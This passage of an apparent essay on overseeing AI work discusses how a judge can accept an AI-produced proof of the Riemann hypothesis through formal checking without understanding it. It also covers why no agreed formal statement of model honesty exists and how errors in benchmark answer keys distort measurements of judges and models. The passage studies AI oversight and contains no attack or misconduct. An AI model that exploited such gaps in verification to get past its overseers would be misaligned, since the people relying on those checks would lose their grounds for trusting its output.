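People therefore have excellent reasons to be confident in a result they don't yet understand. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of AI systems, but the working draft still relies on thirteen intermediate claims it doesn't prove. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

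De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that the AI's Riemann proof falls short because a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. That complaint is fair if the aim is to understand prime numbers. But an overseer who only has to decide whether to accept the theorem can do so safely without that insight. Her confidence is justified because it comes from the checks on the proof rather than from a persuasive explanation. Relying on those checks doesn't make her better at judging a later argument that has no formal proof.

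The judge's task also becomes smaller. She has to be satisfied that the formal statement is the right one and that the checking was sound, but she doesn't have to follow 17 million lines. A perfect proof of a badly worded statement could still mislead her, and a computer can't check whether the wording captures what people meant. Mathematicians already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but there is no agreed formal statement of what it means for a model to be honest.

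As proof checkers settle more questions, the remaining uncheckable questions may become less like the ones judges can practise on. A judge's record on checkable questions could then become less relevant even as it grows longer. But each newly settled question can test the judges if someone recorded their verdicts beforehand.

Questions can also turn out to be less checkable than they seemed. Chandra and colleagues first marked GPT-6 Astra, the best of the AI systems they tested, as wrong on several physics problems. The experts who had supplied the answers then rechecked their solutions and found subtle errors, and in each of these cases the model had been right. Its final score was 49 out of 50. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Experts examined apparent model failures from six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of them to errors in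 the benchmarks.

A faulty key affects a judge's score as well. If 3% of its answers are wrong, a judge with a measured error of 5% may be wrong on anywhere from 2% to 8% of questions. The distortion is worst when measuring how often she catches wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong, and the key is wrong on 20 others. The key then marks 40 of the model's answers as wrong. A perfect judge would accept the 20 that are actually correct, so she would appear to miss half of the model's errors.

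Experimenters can reduce this problem by having experts re-examine every answer on which the model and the answer key disagree, as Chandra and colleagues did. But if the model and the experts make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to investigate, and a judge who also makes it will be marked correct.
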